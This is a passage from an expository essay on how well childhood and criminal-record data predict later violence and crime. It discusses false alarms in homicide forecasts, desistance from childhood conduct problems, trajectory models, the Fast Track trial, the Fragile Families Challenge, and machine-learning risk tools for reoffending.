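Logistic regression, a standard method that estimates a probability from facts about a person, produced almost no false alarms because it flagged almost nobody. Random forests, which combine the predictions of hundreds of simple decision trees, identified 43% of the people who were later charged, but raised about 13 false alarms for each correct flag.

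Much of this contrast comes from how Berk and colleagues set the cut-off, though they present it as evidence for random forests. Probation officials had said that missing a killer was about ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the researchers tuned the random forests, but not the logistic regression, to that ratio. With a lower cut-off, the logistic regression would have flagged more people, caught more of the later suspects and raised more false alarms.

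The ten-to-one ratio is also easy to misread. It set the number of false alarms for each killer the forecast missed, not for each one it caught. When the researchers tested the random forests on a separate set of people, the forecast flagged 2,340 of them. It was right about 147 and wrong about 2,193, or about 15 false alarms for each correct flag. It failed to flag 198 killers.

No cut-off gets rid of both false alarms and missed cases. To do that, a forecaster would need information that distinguishes killers from other people more clearly.

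### Were some of the false alarms really correct?

Defenders of such forecasts can reply that some of the supposed false alarms were correct. A flagged man may have killed someone without being caught, or somebody's help may have stopped him from killing. Both surely happen, and we can estimate how much difference they could make.

In Pittsburgh, police arrested 33 young men for homicide whom no court convicted. Loeber and Farrington suggest several explanations, including weak evidence, intimidated witnesses and racial discrimination, so some of these men were probably guilty and others innocent. Childhood poverty and a young or unemployed mother were more typical of the convicted men, while truancy and poor schoolwork were more typical of those who were only arrested. Even if all 33 were guilty and had been among the 439 boys arrested by age 14, the list would have been right about 59 boys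 instead of 26, and the false-alarm share would have been 87% instead of 94%.

Other killers may never have been arrested. Berk and colleagues write that fewer than half of the murders in Philadelphia appear to lead to an arrest. If there was one unknown killer in the Pittsburgh sample for each of the 70 men convicted or arrested, and every unknown killer was also on the list, 71% of the flags would still be false alarms. This estimate strongly favours the forecast, because some of the unknown killers would have been boys without an early arrest, who would add to the number missed.

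The reply is much stronger for less serious violence. For every Pittsburgh man with a conviction for homicide or other serious violence, more than two others admitted serious violence but had no such conviction. If a study counts only convictions, a large share of a forecast's apparent false alarms may be correct predictions. At the extreme, the forecast could be right about three times as often as it appears to be from convictions alone.

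Successful help is harder to count, because nobody can observe a killing that did not happen. The Pittsburgh killers had received various services for their mental and behavioural problems, which evidently did not prevent the homicides, but the same services may have worked for other boys. In simulations in Loeber and Farrington's book, nationwide home visits by nurses and a well-known preschool programme would each prevent an estimated 20 to 24% of homicides.

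If help had already prevented 24% of the killings in Pittsburgh, there would have been about 12 more killers without it. Even if all 12 were on the list of boys arrested by 14, counting them as correct predictions would only lower the list's false-alarm share from 94% to 91%. For half of the list to have been correct, help would have had to stop about 194 of the boys on it from killing. Only 37 boys in the whole sample killed someone.

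Undetected crimes and timely help can therefore explain only some of the false alarms about homicide. Most of the flagged boys were never going to kill anyone, and many did not stay violent. Hoge and colleagues attribute the false alarms in forecasts of chronic violence partly to young people who are violent only at one stage of their development.

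## Why many children with serious conduct problems stop

Many of the children wrongly predicted to become violent or criminal did fight, steal and bully when adults rated them, but later stopped. Criminologists call this desistance, which means stopping antisocial or criminal behaviour and not returning to it. In the cohorts with good childhood records, between half and three-quarters of the children with early conduct problems stop by their teens. Researchers disagree about why they stop and whether anyone could have predicted which children would.

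### When has someone stopped?

Researchers cannot be certain that a man has stopped offending for good while he is still alive. A 26-year-old with no convictions for four years may have given up crime, but he may also have been in prison or abroad, or have become better at avoiding the police. Some men who seem to have stopped will start again, and others will stop soon after the study ends.

Terrie Moffitt, a psychologist who works on the Dunedin study, predicted in 1993 that boys who became delinquent only in their teens, whom she called "adolescence-limited", would stop as they became adults. But at 26, the men in the study who had started in their teens still reported about as many conduct problems as those who had been in trouble since childhood. Odgers, Moffitt and colleagues (2008) therefore renamed the group "adolescent-onset" in *Female and male antisocial trajectories*.

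Changes in measurement can also look like changes in behaviour. The Dunedin researchers asked parents and teachers about the young children, added the children's own reports in adolescence, and relied on self-reports alone in adulthood. A symptom counted if any of them reported it, so it had fewer chances of being counted in adulthood. The questions also changed, and missed work replaced missed school. Bullying fell from 17% of the boys at 15 to 2.5% at 18, but their behaviour probably did not change that much.

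### How many children stop

Estimates of how many of these children stop usually come from a review by Fairchild, van Goozen and colleagues (2013), *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour*. *A Long-Term Look at "Early Starters"* (Cyr, 2018) reports that this review cites population studies in which 50 to 70% of children with early problems stopped before adolescence. Results from Dunedin and from the Quebec study of aggression fall in or near this range. The two middle columns of the table give shares of all the boys, girls or children in the cohort.

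| Children followed | Problems continued | Problems stopped | Share of early starters who stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunedin boys with extreme problems both at home and at school | 7% | 8% | 53% |
| Dunedin boys grouped by a statistical model, ages 7 to 26 | 10.5% | 24.3% | 70% |
| Dunedin girls grouped by a statistical model, ages 7 to 15 | 7.5% | 20.0% | 73% |
| Quebec children with high aggression, ages 6 to 12 | 9.5% | 13.1% | 58% |

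(The Quebec row leaves out children whose aggression worried only their mothers.)

The two rows for Dunedin boys describe the same cohort, so the gap between 53% and 70% comes from different definitions of serious conduct problems. For the lower figure, a boy had to show extreme problems on at least three of four assessments between ages 5 and 11, with his parents and teachers agreeing. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that also included boys with milder or briefer problems, who were more likely to stop.

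How many children count as having stopped also depends on how much they have to improve. In *Adolescence-Limited and Life-Course-Persistent Antisocial Behavior*, Moffitt (1993) describes a study of the most aggressive 5% of a sample of third-grade boys. Ten years later, 39% of them were still in the top 5%, and the whole group was still more aggressive than the median. So 61% would count as improved if that means leaving the top 5%, but none would if it means falling to the median.

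Some of this movement is due to chance. A boy who scores in the top 5% in a given year may have a new stepfather, a weak teacher or a rater in a bad mood, and his score will probably drop the next year even if he hasn't changed much. Studies that require several bad years in a row include fewer such boys, which is another reason they find that a smaller share stop.

Where researchers find the children also affects how many appear to stop. Border and colleagues recruited teenagers through clinics and courts, and most later reported an adult arrest. But these teenagers were still in serious trouble in adolescence, so the sample excluded anyone who had stopped at nine. Cyr points out that several studies often cited as evidence about early starters began measuring at ages 10 to 12, so they also miss children who stopped before then.

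Cyr's own analysis used 754 mostly high-risk children from Fast Track, whose parents rated them six times between kindergarten and seventh grade. Problems declined in two groups, but these had started with low or moderate scores. In the two groups with the worst problems, scores stayed high or rose. The most troubled children in poor, high-crime districts may therefore stop less often, or later, than the Dunedin figures suggest.

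### Moffitt's two kinds of offender

In her 1993 theory, Moffitt tried to reconcile two facts. The most antisocial boys tend to stay antisocial for years, yet the share of people who behave antisocially rises almost tenfold in adolescence and then falls steeply. According to figures she cites, almost 85% of former delinquents have stopped offending by age 28.

She argued that the teenage peak is made up of two kinds of people. A small group, fewer than 10% of males, whom she called "life-course-persistent", behave antisocially at every age. Their troubles begin with subtle problems of brain development, which show up as a difficult temperament, weak verbal skills or hyperactivity. Such a child would be hard for any parent to raise, and his parents are often poor, harsh or struggling themselves. Other children reject him, he falls behind at school, and he misses the chance to learn better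 ways of dealing with people.

Adolescence-limited offenders far outnumber persistent offenders and had fairly ordinary childhoods. At 15 they have adult bodies but few adult rights, which Moffitt called the "maturity gap". They copy the persistent boys, who seem to do as they please. Once they can have jobs and homes of their own, they gain less from crime and go back to ordinary life, unless an addiction or a criminal record holds them back. Moffitt called such obstacles "snares".

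The theory predicts that researchers will find both groups in any population they follow from childhood, that only the persistent group will have had serious problems early in life, and that the two groups will diverge in adulthood. In Dunedin, about 5% of the boys were rated above average for antisocial behaviour at all seven assessments from age 3 to 15, and parents, teachers and the boys themselves all described them as very antisocial. Between 11 and 15, about a third of the boys also became delinquent. By 15 these newcomers were breaking as many kinds of law, and as often, as the boys whose antisocial behaviour had started in preschool.

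The two groups also had different childhoods, as predicted. Moffitt and Caspi (2001), in *Childhood predictors differentiate life-course persistent and adolescence-limited antisocial pathways*, compared them on 26 childhood measures. They found inadequate parenting, neurological and learning difficulties, and poorly controlled behaviour in the persistent group but not in the adolescence-limited group. The persistent group had ten boys for every girl, while the adolescence-limited group had 1.5.

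In *Male antisocial behaviour in adolescence and beyond*, Moffitt (2018) reports that reviews of more than 100 longitudinal studies have found groups like those she described. The prediction about adulthood was less accurate. The late starters had better lives than the persistent men, but their behaviour at 26 showed that many were slow to stop.

### The boys who started early and stopped

The 1993 theory did not account for children whose conduct problems start early and then stop. Moffitt and her colleagues first reported a group of such boys in 1996. They called it the "recovery" group, and it was about the same size as the persistent group. After following up with the men at age 26, they concluded that "recovery" was the wrong word.

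In *Prediction of Differential Adult Health Burden by Conduct Problem Subtypes in Males* (2007), Odgers, Caspi and colleagues later found a larger version of the group, which they called "childhood-limited". They followed 526 males and compared their lives at about age 32.

| Group | Share of the boys | Violent conviction, ages 26 to 32 | Reported violence in past year, age 32 | Anxiety disorder, age 32 | Homeless or taken in by others, ages 26 to 32 |
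|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | 45.6% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Childhood-limited | 24.3% | 6.0% | 5.8% | 24.8% | 3.4% |
| Adolescent-onset | 19.6% | 10.2% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 6.1% |
| Life-course-persistent | 10.5% | 32.7% | 30.6% | 32.7% | 20.4% |

The childhood-limited men were doing fairly well. Together with the low group, they made up 70% of the cohort's men but served only 2.5% of its months in jail. Odgers and colleagues concluded that the childhood-limited men's health was within the cohort's normal range, though a quarter of them had an anxiety disorder. They also had more violent convictions than the low group, but that comparison is shaky because only one man in the low group (0.4%) had a violent conviction.

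Results from other cohorts are mixed. Quebec children whose aggression had declined by age 12 were still almost four times as likely to face a criminal charge by age 25 as children whose aggression had always been low. In Cyr's study, people whose moderate problems had declined had more mental health problems at age 25 than those who had started with few problems. But the British men whose problems ended before age 16 had no more convictions than others. *Conduct Problem Trajectories Between Age 4 and 17* found that the persistent group was not significantly more aggressive or prone to rule-breaking in early adulthood than the childhood-limited group.

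The most important Dunedin result for prediction is that, at age seven, the boys who would persist and the boys who would stop had similar numbers of symptoms. An adult who saw only those symptoms could not have told the two groups apart, and about 14% of the combined group had a violent conviction between ages 26 and 32. The 32.7% in the table applies only to men whose behaviour the researchers had already followed to age 26.

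### How a statistical model finds the groups

Researchers usually find such groups with trajectory modelling. They start with a series of scores for each person. In Dunedin, these were counts of up to six conduct problems at eight ages between 7 and 26. The researchers assume that the cohort is a mixture of a fixed number of groups, each with its own typical curve over time. A computer then searches for the curves and group sizes that best fit everyone's scores.

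The researchers repeat this with two groups, three groups and so on. More groups always allow a closer fit, so they use measures that penalise extra complexity. For the Dunedin males, one such measure improved by 197 points with a fourth group but by only 14 with a fifth, so Odgers and colleagues kept four.

Next, the model works out how likely each person is to belong to each group:

Probability of a group, given a person's scores = (group's share of the cohort × chance of those scores in that group) ÷ (the same product added up over all the groups)

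Researchers then put each person in the most likely group. The match is imperfect because many people's scores fall between two curves. Odgers and colleagues warn readers to treat the curves as approximations.

The formula also shows why the model can't do the same in childhood. Take a boy of seven whose score fits the persistent and childhood-limited curves equally well, and fits neither of the other two. His score doesn't distinguish between the two groups, so the probability that he will persist depends only on their sizes, and is 10.5 ÷ (10.5 + 24.3), or 30%. Suppose that by 11 his later scores are four times as likely in a persistent boy as in one who stops. The probability is now 42 ÷ (42 + 24.3), or 63%. By 26 it may be close to 0% or 100%, but by then he has already either persisted or stopped.

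Calling a boy "life-course-persistent" therefore describes a history he doesn't yet have. Moffitt made much the same point in 1993, writing that nobody could sort delinquent teenagers into her two groups from their behaviour at a single point in time. She cited an American study that tried to separate future career offenders from temporary ones at their first arrest. Predictions based on the offence, age, sex, race, class, friends and attitudes together were no better than chance, and adding the extent of their delinquency and their emotional problems improved on chance by only 7%.

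The sizes of the groups also depend on researchers' choices. Moffitt and Caspi first used cut-offs based on boys' scores, which put 32 boys, or 7%, on the "life-course-persistent" path. When they switched to cut-offs based on both sexes, the number rose to 47 boys, or 10%. Only six girls, about 1%, met these cut-offs, but when Odgers and colleagues modelled the girls separately, 7.5% of them were in a group whose conduct problems started early and persisted.

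A model of this kind often divides people into groups even if their behaviour varies along a smooth range. *Trajectories of Antisocial Behavior and Psychosocial Maturity From Adolescence to Young Adulthood* (Monahan, Steinberg and colleagues, 2009) cites a review of more than 80 studies that typically found three to five groups, with slightly more when researchers used self-reports than when they used arrest records. Criminologists were still arguing in 2005 over whether the groups were "fact or fiction", a phrase that Sampson and Laub (2005) took from their critics, Daniel Nagin and Richard Tremblay.

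### Delinquent boys followed to age 70

Robert Sampson and John Laub had started that argument with what was then the longest follow-up of offenders. They traced the lives and crimes of 500 boys whom courts had sent to reform school in the 1940s, following them up to age 70. The criminologists Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck had studied the same boys in their youth.

*Life-Course Desisters?* (2003) found no distinct group of these men who kept offending at a stable rate as they aged. Childhood characteristics, differences between individuals and family background did not predict a man's long-term path. Crime eventually declined in every group, including among men who had many risk factors in childhood.

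Sampson and Laub found that almost all of these boys, who had serious records by their teens, eventually slowed down or stopped offending. This seriously challenges the idea of life-course persistence. A forecast that any of them would be "persistent" needs an end age, because a man who is still offending at 30 may have stopped by 50.

The second finding is easier to overstate, because all 500 boys were already serious delinquents and most had probably had troubled childhoods, which left little to tell them apart. Childhood behaviour was poor at predicting which of them would have long criminal careers and which would have short ones, but the population cohorts show that it is good at separating future delinquents from other boys.

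The London cohort supports this distinction. *Contemporary Developments in the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development* (2025) reports that, based on convictions up to age 61, no childhood factor predicted both whether a boy would be convicted and how long his criminal career would last. Correctly predicting that a boy will be convicted therefore gives little basis for saying how long he will go on offending.

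Sampson and Laub attributed stopping largely to "turning points" in the men's adult lives, mainly marriage, steady work and military service. A wife expects a man home at night and an employer expects him at work in the morning, and he could lose the marriage or the job if he keeps offending. Laub and Sampson wrote for The Society Pages that stronger ties to families, jobs and structured service can lead offenders to stop, and they urged policymakers to look for moments when such ties could form.

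The best evidence concerns marriage. In an analysis that followed the 500 men to age 32, the odds of crime were about 35% lower when a man was married than when the same man was not, according to a summary on the Scholars Strategy Network's page for John H. Laub. For example, a man with a 40% chance of offending in a year when he was unmarried would have about a 30% chance in a year when he was married.

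Comparing each man with himself removes differences that stay fixed, such as his childhood or his intelligence, but not changes that happen around the time of a wedding. A man who has already stopped drinking may find it easier to marry, and marriage would then appear to have caused a change that began earlier. Even if marriage caused the entire 35% difference, that would not improve forecasts made in childhood, because nobody knows which seven-year-olds will marry or whom they will marry.

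### Moffitt's reply

Moffitt accepts that the Glueck men's offending fell steeply with age and that even chronic offenders rarely commit crimes late in life. In her 2018 review, she points out that Sampson and Laub nevertheless found a chronic group and a group that stopped early in their own models. She also cites a Dutch study of more than 5,000 offenders, in which a small group was still regularly convicted in their seventies, and the London cohort, in which a chronic group was still being convicted at 56.

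Her other argument is that many persistent offenders disappear from crime records because they go to prison, fall ill or die young, not because they reform. This must account for some of the decline by age 70, but in Dunedin it can't have hidden much continued offending by early middle age. Persistent men there spent an average of 18 months in prison between 26 and 38, so they were free for about seven-eighths of that time. *Life-Course Persistent Antisocial Behavior and Accelerated Biological Aging* (2022) reports that four members of the persistent group (4.3%) had died by age 45, a smaller share than in the adolescent-onset group.

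The Dunedin figures partly support both sides. Between ages 26 and 38, members of the persistent group averaged 5.3 convictions each, compared with 1.1 in the adolescence-limited group and 0.31 in the low group. Moffitt writes that most of the persistent men had not given up crime, because 55% had a conviction in those twelve years. But 45% had none, even though the researchers had labelled them persistent after following them to age 26.

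Much of the dispute goes away if we separate a person's rank from his level of offending. Monahan and colleagues compare this to height, since a tall child usually remains tall for his age as he grows. Antisocial behaviour can similarly decline without changing a person's rank. The share of Dunedin males who got into fights fell from 59% at age 7 to 29% at 26 and 11% at 32, so a man could stay near the top of his cohort and still fight much less than he used to. Moffitt is right that the worst-behaved boys often keep their rank into their thirties, even though their level of offending falls, as Sampson and Laub argue.

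The two sides still disagree about turning points. Moffitt's theory predicts that persistent offenders will gain less from marriage or work, because they bring their old ways of treating people into both. Sampson and Laub argue that even a man with a terrible childhood can stop offending. Offending declined in every group of Glueck men, which supports Sampson and Laub over the very long run, but it doesn't show how much of the decline came from marriage and work and how much from ageing.

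### Can anyone tell in advance who will stop?

In Dunedin, boys who persisted had worse early lives on average than boys who stopped. Odgers and colleagues compared seven factors, six of which appear here.

| Early factor | Boys who persisted | Boys who stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 37.7% | 12.3% |
| Parent with a criminal conviction | 31.1% | 9.6% |
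| Family of low social class | 40.7% | 21.9% |
| Maltreatment | 23.6% | 12.5% |
| IQ below 85 | 30.2% | 22.8% |
| Poorly controlled temperament at age 3 | 17.0% | 21.3% |

Only the differences in ADHD, parents' convictions and social class were clearly larger than chance would produce. If anything, the boys who stopped had been slightly harder to control at age three than those who did not.

Even ADHD, the strongest of these factors, leaves a lot of doubt about which boys will persist. Among Dunedin boys with early conduct problems, 30% persisted. Calculated from the percentages in the table, the rate was about 57% for those with ADHD and 24% for those without. More than four in ten boys with both conduct problems and ADHD therefore stopped, and most of the boys who persisted did not have ADHD.

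A teacher of seven-year-olds couldn't have used even this information, because the researchers diagnosed ADHD when the boys were 11, 13 and 15, and asked about their parents' convictions in 1998, when the boys were adults. Some parents may have been convicted only after the childhood years when knowing about it would have been useful.

Studies don't consistently find the same predictors of which children will stop. Cyr's review lists more than a dozen factors that have distinguished children whose problems persisted from those who stopped, including low family income, a young mother, harsh parenting and fearlessness, but notes that most have not been replicated. A Canadian study found that hyperactivity did not distinguish boys with lasting aggression from boys whose aggression declined. One study found that depression was more common in the mothers of children who stopped, while another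 found it equally common in both groups. Cyr concludes that clinicians can't yet reliably tell the two kinds of children apart, and Moffitt wrote in the same year that no single assessment could separate her two kinds of offender.

Signs of stopping may become clearer in adolescence, as self-control develops. Monahan and colleagues studied 1,105 young men from Philadelphia and Phoenix who had committed serious offences, interviewing them repeatedly between the ages of 14 and 22. Those who kept offending had weaker impulse control, were less able to hold back aggression and thought less about the future than those who stopped. Because the researchers measured maturity and offending over the same years, the findings are more useful for describing people who are stopping than for predicting who will stop.

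How long the problems have lasted is still the most useful evidence of whether a child will stop. Odgers and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis of conduct disorder should perhaps require problems that last for years instead of months, since that would exclude more of the boys who are about to stop. The drawback is that parents of a violent eight-year-old need help now and can't wait until he is 11 to find out whether he is one of those boys.

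### Whether help can change the outcome

Fast Track began helping some high-risk children and their families in first grade. Staff identified 891 high-risk children by screening 9,594 kindergartners, first through teachers and then through parents. In schools randomly assigned to the programme, it ran through tenth grade and provided training and home visits for parents, reading tutors, and groups in which children practised making friends and solving disputes. Later sessions covered drugs, relationships and work.

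In their school years, the children in the programme were less aggressive and had fewer juvenile arrests than the control group. By age 25, they also had less serious records of violent and drug crime. McCabe, Godwin and colleagues then followed them to age 31 in *Fast Track Intervention Effects and Mechanisms of Action Through Established Adulthood* (2024).

| Outcome | Programme | Control |
|---|---|---|
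| Any mental health, behaviour or substance problem at 25 | 59% | 69% |
| Any mental health, behaviour or substance problem at 31 | 44% | 43% |
| No adult conviction by 31 | 42% | 43% |
| No violent conviction by 31 | 60% | 60% |
| No drug conviction by 31 | 67% | 74% |

The ten-percentage-point gap at age 25 is good evidence that the outcomes forecast for children in kindergarten can be changed. About one in ten children in the programme avoided such problems when they would otherwise have had them.

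By age 31, the gap between the programme and control groups had closed. McCabe and colleagues suggest that the control group caught up because such problems become less common after the mid-twenties, and that group's fall from 69% to 43% fits this. But this can't explain the lack of a difference in convictions, which add up over a lifetime. A man who stops offending at 28 still has the conviction he got at 22, so if the programme had kept many people out of court altogether, the difference should still be visible. Slightly more people in the programme group had a drug conviction, though their drug records were less often serious.

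McCabe and colleagues also report that the programme improved children's social skills, and that children with better social skills had fewer convictions as adults. They estimate that, through its effect on social skills alone, the programme raised the odds of never having a violent conviction by 21%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two groups, because children were offered the programme at random but their skills did not improve at random. Children who learned quickly may have had calmer homes or milder problems to begin with. If the estimate is right, something else about the programme group must have cancelled the benefit, since the same share of both groups had a violent conviction.

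Fast Track's lasting effects may be easier to see in violence within families. *The randomized controlled trial Fast Track multilevel intervention for children* (2026) followed the programme's effects across three generations and reports that it interrupted the transmission of violence from parents to children. Earlier work had found that people who went through the programme were less likely to hit their own children as punishment, which conviction counts would not show.

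## How far more data and better algorithms improve the forecast

By age 25, people who had been through the Fast Track programme had fewer problems than the control group, so some of their outcomes were not yet settled when teachers rated them in kindergarten. A forecast can also go wrong because the forecaster lacks important facts about a child, or has seen too few similar children to know how they usually turn out. Schools could collect more facts and researchers could follow more children, but neither can record events that have not happened yet, such as a father's death or a good first job.

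Computers can search thousands of facts about a person for patterns that a teacher would miss. This should produce much better forecasts if most errors come from poor tools, but it will help little if most come from events later in the person's life.

### 160 teams with the same data

The largest test of this idea was the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 research teams tried to predict how the same American children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. The families came from a study of children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000. Its researchers had collected data at each child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9 by questioning parents, teachers and carers, observing some families at home and testing the children's cognitive development. This gave the teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

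The teams predicted six outcomes, including the child's school grades and perseverance and whether the main carer had lost a job. The organisers gave them the outcomes for half of the families to build their models, then scored the models on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that even the best predictions were not very accurate. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark, a linear regression (a weighted sum) that used four variables picked by an expert.

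The organisers measured accuracy with R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who predicts the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of the squared errors from always predicting the average)

Perfect prediction gives an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average gets 0. The best model for grades had an R² of 0.19, meaning its squared errors were 19% smaller than if it had predicted the average grade for every child. Its typical error was only about 10% smaller. Accuracy was also low for the other five outcomes.

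Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of the error depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the technique they used, so the teams tended to do badly on the same children. If a better algorithm could have solved the problem, at least a few of the 160 teams should have done much better than the rest on these children. However, all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families, so the Challenge can't show how well they would have predicted with a hundred times as many.

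None of the Challenge's six outcomes was violence or crime, and its forecasts covered six years rather than twenty, so the R² for grades can't be applied to forecasts of adult violence, which might be easier or harder to make. The Challenge is better evidence against the more general hope that an algorithm with enough variables can predict what a few well-chosen facts can't.

### Why the same children surprised everyone

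Some of the organisers then interviewed members of 40 families to find out what had happened (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). They included a disproportionate number of families in which the child's grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted.

A girl called Bella had a stable early childhood, but by 15 she was fighting at school and struggling in class. Since the last childhood survey, her father had died unexpectedly and her mother had become depressed. A boy called Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had been working in the basement, where he played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

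For other children, the important fact already existed at age 9, but the survey had missed it. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and Lola got better grades than predicted. Hennessey described physical fights in her interview and said her mother had sometimes put her out of the house or called the police. She had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers, so the data did not distinguish her from a child who found her mother a bit distant.

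Lundberg and colleagues divide a forecast's error into irreducible error, which no algorithm can remove without further facts about each person, and learning error, which is any error beyond that of the best possible forecast. Suppose 100 boys look identical in the data and 30 of them become violent. The best possible forecast for each boy is 30%. If violence counts as 1 and no violence as 0, the average squared error of that forecast is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, which is the irreducible error. A model that has learned from only a handful of such boys might put the risk at 50%. Its average squared error would be 0.25, and the extra 0.04 would be learning error.

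With more cases to learn from, the model's estimate would move towards 30% and its error towards 0.21, but no lower. To reduce the error further, the forecaster needs a new fact about the boys. Suppose 40 of them have a violent parent, and 24 of these 40 become violent, compared with six of the other 60. The best forecasts are now 60% and 10%, and the error falls to 0.15. "Irreducible" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since better measurement can remove some of this error. Only the part due to later events cannot be removed on the day of the forecast.

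Collecting more facts about each child can reduce the irreducible error but also increase the learning error. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions have more possible combinations of answers than there are people alive, so when a model has thousands of variables, its training data will almost never include anyone exactly like the child being assessed. Researchers therefore have to assume that the facts combine in some simple way. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even a fairly simple model, with 1,000 variables and every pairing of two of them, has 500,500 weights to estimate. The Challenge had data on 2,121 families from which to estimate them.

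The interviews don't show how much of the error came from each source. There were only 40 families, many of them selected for being surprising, and anyone who talks to a family long enough will find something that seems to explain a child's grades, such as the loss of a father, even though many children lose a father and keep their grades up. Lundberg and colleagues guarded against this by not telling the main interviewer the child's predicted or actual grades, but the families knew how things had turned out. The most useful finding may be that the researchers did not come across any small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

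### What is predictable at 15

The six outcomes in the Challenge could have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. They had more than 15,000 variables and had spent hundreds of hours preparing the data. On outcomes that the Challenge had also covered, their models were about as accurate as those of the winning teams.

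| What the models predicted at age 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Whether the main carer was married to the child's other parent | 0.63 |
| The child's height | 0.62 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median outcome about a parent only | 0.11 |
| Median outcome about the child only | 0.02 |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 |

For 31% of the outcomes, the model that Cantrell and colleagues selected did no better than predicting the average. Across all the outcomes, the selected models had a median gain in R² of 0.01 over a regression that used a single variable.

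The outcomes at the top of the table change slowly, and much of what determined them could already be seen at age 9. For example, a child's sex alone predicts later height with an R² of 0.33. Adding the child's height at 9 relative to other children raised the R² to 0.62, as high as the best of the thousands of complex models. The parents' lives were easier to predict than the children's, perhaps because adults' lives are more settled, although the study can't rule out other explanations.

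Early conduct problems are an earlier form of the behaviour that counts as crime in adults, much as a child's height is an earlier stage of adult height. That may be why a simple rating by a teacher predicts adult crime at all, and why Border and colleagues found that family and friends added so little to the prediction once they knew a teenager's symptoms. But a child's fighting is a far less reliable guide to adult behaviour than a child's height is to adult height.

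Cantrell and colleagues also found that broad outcomes, which combine several survey answers, were easier to predict than single answers (a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02). Combining answers partly cancels out the chance influences on each one. For the same reason, years of repeated antisocial behaviour should be easier to forecast than one serious assault.

A forecast with a low R² can still be useful for ranking people. Used as a risk score, the four aggression groups in Quebec have an AUC of about 0.72 but an R² of only about 0.10, both calculated from the same percentages. The score often ranks two children in the right order, but most children's outcomes are still far from the probability it gives them.

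These results do not set a permanent limit. Cantrell and colleagues built their models with standard software and trained them on data from half of the families, because they are saving the other half for a final check. They did not test newer methods, such as models that other researchers have already trained on many different tables of data.

Government registers can supply far more cases than a survey, but they may leave out the information that matters most for prediction because officials collect the data to run public services. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study of births and adoptions in which a small survey gave better predictions than a large register, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reports low accuracy even with records of a full population. In crime prediction, BOCSAR's models used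 register data on a New South Wales birth cohort and still missed about four in five of the young people who later had contact with the justice system.

### Adults who already have a record

Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the forecast covers a very short time or when past values of an outcome are a good guide to future ones. Forecasts about adult offenders should benefit from both, because the forecaster has a criminal record instead of a teacher's assessment of a six-year-old, and usually needs to look only a few years ahead.

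In 2012 the psychiatrist Seena Fazel and colleagues reviewed how well risk instruments had predicted violence and other offending in 73 samples totalling 24,827 people. *Concerns over accuracy of tools to predict risk of repeat offending* (Engineering Evil, 2012), a copy of the press release, reports that the instruments appeared to identify low-risk people very accurately. But the reviewers concluded that the evidence did not support using the instruments alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

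When an outcome is uncommon, even a poor instrument will be right about most of the people it labels "low risk".

In a newer review, *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025), Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, including Fazel, examined 40 models that used complex methods such as neural networks and random forests. The AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The 0.99 came from a Brazilian model whose developers did not report how many violent people were in its training data. Half of the models had fewer than ten violent cases for each variable (an Austrian model had 46 cases for 37 variables), so they had probably partly fitted chance patterns.

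The table shows some of the models for violent reoffending.

| Model | Method | Violent cases | AUC where developed | AUC in another place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2007 | Neural network | 91 | 0.72 | – |
| United Kingdom, 2011 | Neural network | 343 | 0.71 | – |
| United States, 2017 | Boosted decision trees | 6,455 | 0.72 | – |
| United States, 2023, two-year forecast | Boosted decision trees | 8,526 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
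| United States, 2023, six-month forecast | Boosted decision trees | 1,755 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The 2017 model had about 70 times as many violent cases as the Swedish one, but its AUC was no higher. The studies covered different people and lengths of time, so this is not a clean test of what more data can do, but it gives no sign of a steady improvement. The six-month forecast looked much better than the two-year forecast in the place where the six-month forecast was developed, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared in another place.

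Only three of the 38 studies in the review tested a model on data from a separate place or period. One of these models, developed in America with 5,771 violent cases, held up fairly well. Its AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.77 in a later period. Kozhevnikova and colleagues recommend none of the 40 models for use. They also advise against complex methods for ordinary records with a moderate number of variables, where simpler statistics usually predict as well and often give more trustworthy probabilities.

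Claims about new systems need the same scrutiny. Michigan's prison service planned to start testing a system in December 2026 that it expects to predict violence about 30% more accurately. Cartwright (2026) notes in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the service did not explain in its announcement how it calculated this figure.

Most of these AUCs are no higher than those from childhood measures, partly because everyone in a sample of offenders already has a record, so the people easiest to recognise as low-risk are missing.

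Yet with the same AUC, a forecast that an adult offender will reoffend can be right much more often, because reoffending is more common. In the earlier example, where the screen had an AUC of 0.75, only 25% of the 200 children with the highest scores had the outcome. If 400 of 1,000 released prisoners reoffend and the AUC is still 0.75, about 144 of the 200 with the highest scores (72%) will reoffend.

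### Simple rules and untrained people

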